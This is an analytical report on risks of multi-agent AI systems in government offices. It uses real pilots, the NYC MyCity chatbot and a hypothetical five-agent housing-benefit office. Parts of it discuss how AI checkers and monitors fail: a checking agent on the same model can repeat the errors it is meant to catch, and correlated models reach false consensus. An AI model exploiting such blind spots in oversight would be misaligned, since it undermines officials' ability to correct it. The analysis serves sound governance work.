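# Unforeseen risks of multi-agent AI systems in government bureaucracies

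## How AI agents enter the work of a government office

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of AI agents that can affect what the others know or do. Governments have begun to try such agents on the routine work of public offices, such as sorting post, reading application forms, checking evidence, and preparing decisions on benefits and permits. Unforeseen risks are possible harms that the people who approved a system did not identify. Some of those harms start with one faulty agent. Others arise only because agents pass work to one another inside an organisation that has its own rules about who may decide what. The subject therefore belongs to administrative law and the study of public administration as much as to computer science. Most of the literature is very recent. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) argues in *Governing with agentic AI* that the capabilities of agents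 are developing faster than arrangements for governing them.

### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text in reply to an instruction. On its own, it can draft a letter to a claimant, but it cannot search a register or send the letter. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian industry department, divides an agent into three parts. The model produces the plan and the reasoning. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model as text, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model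 particular tools, such as a database search or a memory of earlier steps.

An agent might be asked to confirm the rent on a housing benefit claim. The model produces a plan to find the lease, read off the monthly rent, and compare it with the figure on the form. The harness searches the case file and finds two leases with different rents. That result goes back into the model, which produces a different next step, perhaps to compare the dates on the leases or message the claimant. The loop continues until the model produces a final result or the harness reaches its step limit. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. An ordinary program would have followed a fixed path, and at the second lease it would have stopped or used whichever document came first.

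Reid and colleagues treat the loop as the test of whether something is an agent, which is stricter than much commercial and official usage. They also warn against reading too much into the vocabulary. Saying that an agent "plans" means only that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and does not imply understanding or intent.

Agents have improved fastest in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Reid and colleagues name law among the fields where agents perform worst, because a qualified practitioner has to judge their work. A decision on a benefit applies law to facts, so the success of coding agents is weak evidence of how agents will do in a benefits office.

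### Several agents and an orchestrator

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another knows or does. The link may be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that both read and write. An office can run many instances of the same agent, and each instance counts as a separate agent because it has its own task and context. Unlike agents that only run side by side, the agents in such a system produce output that depends on what the others have done, and the whole system can behave in ways that, as Reid and colleagues put it, no individual agent's design fully predicts.

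The OECD defines agentic AI systems more narrowly, as generally consisting of several co-ordinated agents that break down tasks and collaborate over extended periods, and *Governing with agentic AI* repeats this definition. The wider definition is more useful for government offices because two departments may each buy an agent from a different supplier, and both agents may write to the same case file even though nobody designed them to work together.

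An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Commercial coding tools already work this way, with one agent starting several others on parts of a problem in parallel. A router simply directs a query to one specialist agent and passes on the original context in full. Often only one agent is active at a time, and Reid and colleagues see minimal scope for miscommunication in this arrangement. An orchestrator, by contrast, writes the other agents' instructions, selects the information each one receives and combines what they return. Every assignment involves a handoff, the point at which one agent or official passes work to the next.

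### What makes an office a bureaucracy

A bureaucracy is an organisation whose offices have fixed areas of authority, are arranged in a hierarchy, follow general rules and work from written files. The German sociologist Max Weber described most of these features a century ago, and he used the word as a neutral term.

A fixed competence means that the power to decide belongs to the post, not to whoever is best informed. A housing office may decide on housing benefit but not on income tax, however much it knows about the claimant's income. Hierarchy means that a superior can instruct and correct a subordinate, and must answer for the unit's work. The written file records what the office knew, what it did and why, and the next official, the auditor and the court all work from it. A bureaucracy also divides consequential work between units and requires approvals, so that the person who assesses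 a claim does not also release the money.

Reid and colleagues point out that organisations have long had to coordinate imperfect actors. They list minimum permissions for each role, separation of duties and audit trails among the practices that organisations can extend to AI agents without reinventing them. On a diagram, a multi-agent system looks much like a government office, with specialised roles, a coordinator above them and a log of what happened.

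The resemblance is partly misleading, however. Law and internal rules divide the labour in an office and attach duties to it, while an engineer divides the labour between agents by judging what works. A log also cannot replace a file, because it records which operations the software carried out but not the reasons that a file must contain for a claimant to contest. In the Bundestag's *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), a written answer to questions from the opposition, Germany's federal government says that its authorities must be able to trace and justify every AI-supported procedure and must document it in the file, and that users must check all results on their merits.

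### From case-by-case decisions to software that acts

Officials used to read each file and decide the case themselves, using whatever discretion (room to choose between lawful outcomes) the law left them. Computers changed this in stages, well before language models existed. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described the change as a move from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. They also used the term screen-level bureaucracy, where digital forms replace paper ones. In a system-level bureaucracy, the choices are built into the software, so whoever turns the policy into code decides thousands of cases at once, before any claimant has applied.

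*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) starts from that move and classifies AI systems into five types. A technical difference gets its own category only if it changes something that matters in public administration, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic behind it. A gain in accuracy alone does not justify a separate category.

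| Type | What marks it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the decision rules in code | Benefit platforms of US states, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS |
| Glass-box | The system learns its rules from data, and experts can still inspect them | Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Pennsylvania, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 |
| Black-box | The system learns its rules from data, and even experts cannot meaningfully inspect them | Amazon's abandoned filter for job applications (a company's system) |
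| General-purpose | Developers train a model on general tasks, and users adapt it to particular ones | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | The system pursues a goal through repeated steps and acts on its environment | Estonia's Bürokratt, still in development |

In the lower rows, agentic systems are a subset of general-purpose systems, which are a subset of black-box systems, so a benefits office that installs an agent also takes on the model's opacity and a dependence on whoever trained it. These can cause problems even when a system has no power to act. The MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, agents also require officials to supervise a process while it runs and be able to intervene in it, as well as check whether its outputs are correct. Rystrøm and colleagues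 also hold that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks.

The older types can also do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break. Every reader can understand the rule, but it may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave. At least someone can find the line of code that produced the refusal. An agent instead leaves a sequence of steps, which may differ between two claims that look alike. This brings back the variation between cases that existed when officials made the decisions, but no official now answers for it.

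A single service can combine several types of automation. A benefit calculation can stay hand-coded while an agent collects the figures that go into it. It is therefore more useful to ask which step an agent performs than whether the service "uses AI agents". Official language does not yet reflect this. When members of the Bundestag asked how the German government distinguishes between assisting AI, decision-preparing AI, partly automated decisions, fully automated decisions, and agentic AI, the answer in the Bundestag paper was a single sentence saying that the government follows the relevant provisions of the EU's AI regulation.

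### Deployment by late 2026

*Governing with agentic AI* notes that nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI in some form, which includes every type in the table. There is much less evidence about agents that act on cases, and it mixes announcements, trials and daily use, which makes their adoption easy to exaggerate.

The best-documented case is in Germany, where the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) launched the Agentic AI Hub in March 2026. The programme was meant to hand routine tasks to autonomous systems that "review requests, analyze documents, and prepare decision proposals" (DigitalService, *Agentic AI Hub*). Nine start-ups tested their products in 20 three-month pilots across 19 of the country's roughly 11,000 municipalities. The government put the budget for materials and services at no more than €500,000, according to an earlier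 answer cited in *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung* (Jünger and Rupp, 2026), a parliamentary question from the opposition party AfD.

According to BMDS's results report, *Deutschland kann KI*, 14 of the 20 pilots were in operational use by the cut-off date of 28 May, and the other six ran in isolated test environments. The software did not decide cases or issue notices on its own in any of the pilots; officials remained responsible for the examination, the release and the final decision. Not all the products were agents in the strict sense, and the ministry sorts them into three levels of autonomy. Two pilots used reactive tools that turn recordings of meetings into minutes, 14 used agents that act within set guardrails, and four used what the ministry calls highly autonomous systems. Seven of the 14 pilots with guardrailed agents modelled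 the offices' own procedures and processed no sensitive data about citizens.

Two of the pilots handled tasks close to the decision on a claim. The town of Nettetal tried an online service for housing benefit that combines fixed-rule workflows with AI. The ministry describes it as a basis for agentic systems. Of 180 visitors, 54 completed the registration and 18 submitted a fully digital application. A second person has to check the work before a claim succeeds. In the district of Borken, a system sorted the documents in applications for long-term care support and then extracted the financial data needed to assess the applicants' assets. One 75-page application came to about 1.3 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The system was 76.7% accurate at sorting documents and 60% accurate at assessing assets, against a target of more than 90%.

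The ministry's own programme produced this evaluation from surveys, interviews and reports by the towns and start-ups, and used it to argue openly for expansion. The reported satisfaction scores and time savings therefore deserve some caution. The Borken figures are more credible because they run against the programme's interest, but they come from one district and one short trial.

British government projects show the difference between AI that answers questions and AI that acts. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) explains that GOV.UK Chat, the government's question-answering assistant, is designed to answer only within the scope of government guidance. In the pilot, some users received no answer because the system could not answer their questions with confidence. This is inconvenient, but it does not change the person's case. The government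 has also announced plans for a more ambitious, agentic assistant. Anthropic, the US company whose Claude models power GOV.UK Chat, says it will guide people through government processes, beginning with employment. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that an optional pilot for job seekers would start later in the year.

Google launched Gemini for Government Services as a preview on 20 October 2026, with the US federal health department and the state of Missouri among the first to try it (MeriTalk, *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users*, 2026). According to Google, possible uses include classifying pay stubs, tax forms and leases and checking their arithmetic. The platform also connects to agents from other suppliers. These are Google's descriptions of the product, not results from an agency.

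The largest reported user count is from South Korea, whose AI Government24 pilot had 28.48 million cumulative users between March and June 2026. The figure comes from the responsible ministry and is relayed in *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026), an article by the technology firm Cognizant. The service recommends procedures to citizens and offers them a button to apply, but it does not process the applications.

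Governments plan to use agents much more widely than they do now. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies intend to pilot agents, and that a World Economic Forum exercise judged half of 70 government functions ready for them. These figures describe intentions and suitability, not current use. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) also warns of pilots that fail to scale.

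Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between AI agents was rare in mid-2026. Organisations had several agents but did not combine them into systems, with coding tools the main exception. The consultations covered a selected group at one point in time and did not include government, but the German pilots suggest that agents there are also poorly connected. BMDS classes 45% of the pilots as isolated software islands. The others lacked interfaces to the offices' existing systems and had to use PDF exports and shared folders instead.

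A government office can acquire a multi-agent system without approving one. Reid and colleagues observe that agents working for different people in one organisation may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, which gives staff access to them by default. Estonia, by contrast, is planning a multi-agent system deliberately. Rystrøm and colleagues report that the long-term plan for Bürokratt is a single interface for citizens that also coordinates the agent systems of different agencies.

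### A housing-benefit office with five agents

The later arguments use the example of an imaginary office that receives 10,000 housing benefit claims a day. Five agents process the claims under an orchestrator. The agents and the orchestrator all run on the same commercial language model, but each has different instructions and tools.

The intake agent reads the form and its attachments and turns them into a structured record of the claimant's household, income, rent and bank account. The evidence agent compares that record with payslips, the lease and the registers of other authorities, and requests whatever is missing. The eligibility agent applies the benefit rules to the record and produces a monthly amount or a refusal. The payment agent enters the amount in the payment system, and the letter agent writes the notice telling the claimant the outcome and the reasons for it. The orchestrator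 opens each case, assigns these tasks and selects the information passed on at each handoff. It also flags claims for reasons such as a missing document, conflicting figures or an unusually high amount. Officials review the flagged claims and can change or stop them. All other claims go through to payment and letter without an official opening the file.

Over an eight-hour day, the office takes in a claim roughly every three seconds, and its five specialist agents complete at least 50,000 pieces of work. Most parts of this design have some counterpart in practice. One of the German products handles incoming documents from the arrival of the post to their transfer into other systems, the Borken system examined financial evidence, and American states have long calculated eligibility with hand-coded software. Connecting all these parts under one orchestrator goes beyond the cases described above.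 So does the treatment of unflagged claims, since the German pilots excluded automated decisions and notices. An office might still arrive at such a design because of the volume of claims. Nettetal had 18 digital applications in its trial and could have two people look at each. At 10,000 claims a day, the same precaution would require 20,000 checks a day.

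## What makes a risk unforeseen

If the imaginary housing-benefit office pays a tenant half of what the law allows, the tenant loses the same amount whether or not the officials who approved the system foresaw the error. If they missed it, what they could have done depends on why they missed it. "Unforeseen" covers at least five different situations, and people also use the word for misuse and for risks that an authority knew about and accepted.

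### Five variants of the housing-benefit office

In the simplest case, a risk is unforeseen because nobody looked for it. Suppose some leases state a weekly rent, but the intake agent records every figure as monthly. A tenant who pays 200 a week enters the system as paying 200 a month and receives far too little assistance. The office tested the agent only on leases from a large housing association, which all state monthly rents. An afternoon of testing on leases from private landlords would have exposed the fault.

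In a second variant, one unit knows about a problem and another does not. Suppose the tax authority knows that its income register runs three months behind, but the housing office does not. The housing office's evidence agent replaces the income on the form with the figure from the register, so someone who lost a job last month still appears to have a salary, and the orchestrator finds no conflicting figures to flag. Testing inside the housing office could easily miss this, because the register returns a plausible number. A telephone call to the tax authority would have revealed the delay. Organisations can also fail to act on warnings they receive, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts.

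Some failures arise only when agents interact. Suppose the office takes a partner's income from the tax register. When the register does not respond, the evidence agent leaves the field empty, as its instructions require. The eligibility agent treats an empty field as no income, also as instructed. Both agents pass their own tests. Then the register goes offline for a morning, and the office awards full benefit to hundreds of couples with a second salary. Reid and colleagues argue that such failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance should address the whole system. Testing both agents together with the register switched off would still reveal this failure. It could also occur without AI, since two ordinary programs can handle a blank field differently.

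A change to the system or its surroundings may also introduce a fault after a sound approval. For example, the supplier might replace the language model with a version that omits from its lease summaries the clause saying heating is included in the rent. Or parliament might change the rent ceiling while the agent's instructions still contain the old one. More testing before approval would not have caught either fault, because neither existed yet.

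Finally, people may change their behaviour in response. Tenants' advice groups notice that the office holds back claims with two leases, so they tell their clients to upload only the current one. The advice is lawful and sensible, but officials had used the older lease to spot landlords who raised the rent just before a claim, and they no longer receive it.

Misuse is different because somebody breaks the rules, as when a claimant forges a payslip or an official has the evidence agent look up a neighbour's income. The advice groups break no rule, and the other four variants need no wrongdoer. Misuse can also be an unforeseen risk if approvers did not anticipate it, but it calls for enforcement as well as better design.

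A risk is accepted if the approvers identified the harm and went ahead. If they noted in the minutes that the intake agent would misread weekly rents and that the office would correct the errors on complaint, the same underpayment is not unforeseen. Nor is the harm unforeseen if the tax authority had passed on its warning, if a joint test had shown the blank-field fault, or if the approvers had expected the model update or the advice to tenants and accepted the effects. Whether a risk was unforeseen or accepted therefore depends on what the approvers knew and when, and a written record made at the time is much better evidence of their knowledge than recollections after the harm.

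### Merton on why people fail to anticipate

The five variants concern where the missing knowledge was. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people who act deliberately fail to anticipate the results, and gave five reasons.

One reason a risk goes unforeseen is ignorance. Merton did not regard all ignorance as blameworthy, because time spent studying one decision is not available for others. Another reason is error, including the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A benefits office that accepted its hand-coded calculator after it passed a fixed set of test cases might accept an AI agent on the same evidence, even though the agent can treat two similar claims differently.

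Another source is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. An office with thousands of tenants waiting for their rent money is in this position. Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act whatever the consequences. The last source is a public prediction that changes the behaviour it concerns. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged them to organise and so helped to prevent that misery. The advice groups produce a similar effect on a smaller scale. The office predicted that claims with a single lease carry little risk, and acting on that prediction changed which claims had a single lease.

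Better testing mainly addresses ignorance and some kinds of error, and it does little when an office's staff are too rushed to read the results.

### MyCity: an error that ordinary testing could have found

Real cases can be hard to assign to one category, as New York City's MyCity chatbot shows. The chatbot, which the city launched in autumn 2023, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Five months after the launch, it told journalists that landlords did not have to accept tenants with federal housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it also failed to give the correct minimum wage and said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

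These were plain questions about well-known rules, and anyone familiar with the city's employment and housing law could have tried them before launch. The journalists used no tricks, and only one chatbot was involved, so the failure did not come from interaction between agents. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute it to insufficient testing on the subject the chatbot was meant to cover. The city's technology office maintains that it did test, but its evidence for 2023 was a one-page summary. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the summary did not show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Most likely nobody had, but the record is too thin to prove it.

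MyCity could also be called an accepted risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that, before the investigation, the chatbot's page carried a note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The co-founder of a firm that worked on the tool had told a panel that month to "expect some bumps". At the same event, the city's commissioner for small businesses mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said that this could not happen to government. So officials knew that chatbots make mistakes, but these accounts contain no evidence that they had identified the answer about tips.

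The warning on the page is broad enough to cover any wrong answer, so it gives an approver nothing to weigh. To accept the tip error as a risk, the city would have had to estimate roughly how many employers might ask and what their workers could lose. It seems reasonable to call a risk accepted only if its description was specific enough to allow such an estimate.

The risk was clearly known after publication on 29 March 2024. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the mayor promised repairs but that the chatbot was still on the city's official website days later. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). The chatbot's wrong answer about tips was therefore probably an unforeseen risk in February, but by April the city had certainly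 accepted that risk.

In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business questions to government services in general. When auditors later asked it about disposing of business waste, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. The technology office claimed an accuracy of more than 95%. The New York City Comptroller objected that the office had used a denominator smaller than the number of questions asked, and calculated an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors' headline figure was that 50 of the 70 users who left a rating in July and August gave a negative one. This figure is weak because users asked more than 2,200 questions in that time, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

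The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and presented its removal as a way to save the city around half a million dollars.

### Perrow's two conditions

A tester could have found MyCity's errors by questioning one program, but the blank-field failure in the housing office requires two agents and a broken register at the same time. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the argument of his 1984 book, starts from the premise that every part of any system can fail. Safeguards usually contain these failures, but occasionally several small ones interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no procedure or training course covered.

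Two conditions make this dangerous. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, where steps follow one another with so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning built into the system, even if rare. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators would have easily handled any of the four on its own. But the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, so the operators followed their training and made matters worse.

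The table applies some of Perrow's features to the office with five agents.

| Feature | Does the office have it? | Could the office remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many parts depend on one component | Yes: all the agents and the orchestrator run on the same model | Partly, by paying for several models |
| Operators have only indirect information | Yes: officials see flags, and do not open the unflagged files | Partly, by opening a sample |
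| Results feed back into earlier steps | To some extent: letters prompt replies, which return to the intake agent | Hardly, since claimants must be able to reply |
| Operators understand the process only in part | Yes: no official can inspect the model's logic | Not with current language models |
| The process allows no delay | Only by design: payment follows assessment at once | Yes, by holding payments overnight |
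| There is little slack in staff | Yes: the staff cannot process 10,000 claims a day by hand | Only by employing more people |

The office partly meets the condition of complexity. Its main sequence, from intake to letter, resembles an assembly line, which Perrow classes as linear because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The shared model and shared case record make the office more complex than an assembly line. Reid and colleagues point out that when an organisation runs many instances of one design, a single flaw can appear identically in all of them, which does not happen in a workforce of independently minded employees.

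Tight coupling is mostly the office's choice. At 10,000 claims in eight hours, a new fault affects 1,250 claims an hour, and if the office pays immediately, the money is gone before an official notices. But a benefit payment can normally wait until the next morning, unlike the cooling of a reactor core, which must be continuous. Perrow observes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. Holding payments overnight would similarly loosen the coupling here, though the office would need an exception for urgent claims, such as one from a tenant who faces eviction that day.

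In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow was sceptical of extra warnings and safeguards because they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how this happened at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. If a government office adds a sixth AI agent to check five others, and it runs on the same model, it might repeat the mistakes it was supposed to catch, and officials might relax because something is checking.

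Not every failure of a multi-agent system is a normal accident. Perrow thought that system accidents were rare, and that failures of single components were far more common and could be prevented. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Challenger space shuttle as true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. His most drastic recommendation, to abandon certain systems, applied to technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once. A benefits office can cause serious and sometimes irreversible harm, but most wrong payments can be corrected.

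### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers disputed that serious accidents are inevitable in such systems. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company. These organisations ran hazardous technology but failed far less often than theories of organisation would suggest. Researchers in this tradition credited leaders who valued safety as much as performance, a culture of reliability at all levels, systematic learning from mistakes and near misses, and ample redundancy.

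Dulac and colleagues reject much of this. They argue that these organisations do not meet Perrow's conditions. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far apart. They also quote La Porte and Consolini's own description of staff who work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Perrow, who is not a neutral source, cites Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, which compared the two theories and found the high-reliability account inadequate.

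For an office that uses agents, the main obstacle is the requirement of nearly full knowledge, because officials cannot inspect the model and the supplier may replace it. Learning from mistakes is also harder than on a flight deck, where everyone sees a bad landing. A tenant who is wrongly refused may give up, and the office then records a closed case. The high-reliability researchers' advice is still worth following, but their success stories are poor evidence that it would be enough.

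Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow's pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooked the cheaper option of making systems simpler and less tightly coupled. That objection also applies well to multi-agent systems in government, because an office can decide how its agents are connected.

### Can approval in advance cover a general agent?

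A more basic objection to approving such systems at all is that advance approval always leaves some possible actions unassessed. On this view, an authority needs a list of the actions a system might take so that it can assess each one, but no complete list exists for a general agent, which works out its own steps. Rystrøm and colleagues come close to this position when they hold that static approaches alone cannot deal with systems that act.

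The second premise is true of an agent's tools, which can be listed, but false of the ways the agent can use them. Suppose the evidence agent has six tools, such as one for searching a register and one for writing to the case file, and may take ten steps on each claim. There are then 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences. Even if every one of the 10,000 daily claims produced a new sequence, the office would need more than 16 years to see them all. This count leaves out the content of each step, and a message to a claimant can contain any text.

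Ordinary software also has far more possible paths than anyone can test, yet authorities approve it. Testers can read the code and work out which inputs it will treat alike, so one test covers thousands of cases. That inference is much less reliable with a language model. When the New York City Comptroller's auditors asked MyCity about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", they got no useful answer. When they moved "kid" to the end, they got a detailed one. Even "NYC" and "nyc" could lead to different results. An approver may therefore learn little from a passed test about the next claim, even if it looks almost the same.

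The first premise is weaker. Governments appoint caseworkers and license doctors without listing everything they might do. They check qualifications, set limits and keep watching. Part of this does not transfer to agents because, as Reid and colleagues note, dismissal and liability do not deter software. But an approver can start from the harms instead of the actions. As Dulac and colleagues put it, nobody has to predict every cause of a sinking in order to provide lifeboats. A daily ceiling on total payments limits the loss from a faulty agent, whatever steps led to it. However, this method only protects against kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. A ceiling on payments, for example, does not help tenants whom the system wrongly refuses.

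Another reply is to narrow what the agents may do. The evidence agent could have read-only access to registers, and the letter agent could choose among approved paragraphs instead of writing freely. Reid and colleagues found that organisations which put agents in front of customers already restrict them tightly, and that the restrictions also reduce the agents' flexibility to solve problems. This seems to have happened in New York. After the first reports, the city appeared to limit the questions that its chatbot would answer, according to The Markup. In the technology office's own 2025 analysis, the chatbot failed to respond to 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered, though the audit does not establish that the restrictions caused this.

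Narrowing an agent far enough does produce a complete list, but the agent is then close to the hand-coded software it was supposed to improve on. Narrowing also works on only one agent at a time, and the two agents in the blank-field example were already very narrow and did only what their instructions allowed. The argument is therefore a valid objection to examining a general agent exhaustively once and then leaving it alone, but not to an approval that limits the possible losses, covers the agents in combination, and lapses when the model, the tools or the rules change.

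## How errors spread between agents and between agencies

To approve several agents to work together, an office has to know how one agent's mistake reaches the others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of the Gradient Institute's 2026 study, describes several ways this happens, including poor communication between agents, cascading errors, and agents agreeing on wrong answers because they run on similar models or conform to one another. In an office that decides from written files, a shared record can also gradually become inaccurate.

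One claim can illustrate all four mechanisms. Suppose a woman applies to the imaginary housing-benefit office. She rents a flat with her brother for 1,200 a month and pays half. She earns 1,500 a month and he earns 2,800. The benefit goes to households with a monthly income below 2,000. Siblings who keep their money separate, as these two do, count as two households, so she is entitled to it.

### Misread handoffs

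The intake agent reads an applicant's form and enters "rent 1,200, occupants 2" in the structured record. Both entries are true, but the record has no field for her free-text explanation that the other occupant is her brother. The evidence agent, which is instructed to establish the household's income, treats two adults at one address as a couple. It finds the brother's salary in the tax register and adds it to hers, which gives a household income of 4,300.

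Neither agent has broken its instructions. A handoff saves the next agent from reading the whole file, so it always leaves something out. The sender has to choose what the receiver will need, and the receiver cannot see what is missing. Officials have the same problem, but an official who is unsure about "occupants 2" can call a colleague. An agent can also ask, if its designers gave it a way to do so and its instructions cover when to ask.

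In practice, agents often fail to ask. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks, mainly working on programming, mathematics and general office-style tasks. Human experts first examined 150 of the records closely and derived 14 types of failure. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and missing or poor verification. In one run, an agent read which kind of username a login required but did not pass this on, and the supervising agent did not ask.

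The systems in the study failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates probably would not apply to a benefits office, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks were more varied than housing claims. The types of failure are more likely to apply, since they concern how agents divide work and exchange information.

### Cascading errors

A cascading error is one that later agents accept as valid input and build on. The eligibility agent receives a misread income of 4,300, compares it with the limit of 2,000 and refuses the claim. The payment agent has nothing to pay. The letter agent writes a clear and polite notice that the household's income is too high. Each of these agents handles its input correctly, and the refusal looks more official at each step. The claim triggers none of the orchestrator's flags, so no official opens the file.

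*MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal, which makes it difficult to work out later which agent failed.

Small error rates add up over a chain of agents. Suppose each of the office's five agents performs its step correctly on 98% of claims, their errors are independent, and no agent corrects another. The share of claims without errors is then 0.98⁵ = 0.904, so about 960 of the 10,000 daily claims contain at least one error. For 99% of claims to be error-free, each agent would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

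All three conditions are assumptions. The 98% figure is well above what the system in the Borken trial achieved, but assuming independence may overstate the number of affected claims. If all five agents tend to fail on the same difficult claims, that number falls towards 200, although each affected claim then contains several errors. Some errors are also harmless, such as a misspelt street name. The same multiplication applies to five officials who pass a file from desk to desk.

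The assumption that no agent corrects another is the easiest to test. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, built a chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the task, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and standardised exams. Because the correct answers were known, Barrak could record at every step whether an agent had corrected a wrong answer or introduced an error.

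Later agents corrected many of the planner's errors. With GPT-4o as planner, the first answer was wrong on about 40% of the exam questions. With a structured handoff, the final answer was wrong on 23% when GPT-4o also filled the other two roles, and on 9% when Claude and Gemini filled them. Review also did some harm. Across all the tests, Claude as critic had a repair rate of 3.04% and a harm rate of 1.90%.

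Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, but this follows partly from the rule for assigning blame. If all three agents get a question wrong, the rule counts it as the planner's error, even if the executor would have failed without the planner's mistake.

The result is encouraging for a benefits office only if later agents can see the original documents. Barrak's executor and critic both received the original question, so they could detect that the planner had misunderstood it. The eligibility agent receives the record but not the form, so it cannot discover the brother, however capable its model is. Giving later agents access to the source documents would allow such corrections, but it would require more processing and widen access to personal data.

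### False consensus

The office might respond by adding a second agent that works out every claim again and compares its result with the first agent's. An official looks at the claim if the results differ, and otherwise the office pays or refuses it. This works as long as the two agents do not make the same mistakes. Agents can agree on a wrong answer because they share a model or defer to one another, which is called false consensus.

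In this example, two checkers each err on 10% of claims, and when both err, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where each checker errs on half of the claims that the other gets wrong.

| Out of 10,000 claims | Independent errors | One errs half the time the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers are wrong | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
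| Both give the same wrong answer, and nobody looks | 60 (0.6%) | 300 (3%) |
| The checkers disagree, and an official looks | 1,840 (18.4%) | 1,200 (12%) |

Correlated errors let five times as many wrong answers through. They also reduce the number of disagreements, so a manager who counts disagreements would conclude that the system had improved.

The 10% error rate and the "half the time" are assumptions. The 60% was measured on multiple-choice tests, and applying it to housing claims is another assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the 60% figure in a study of over 350 models. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each pair of models, it measured how often their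 answers matched on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

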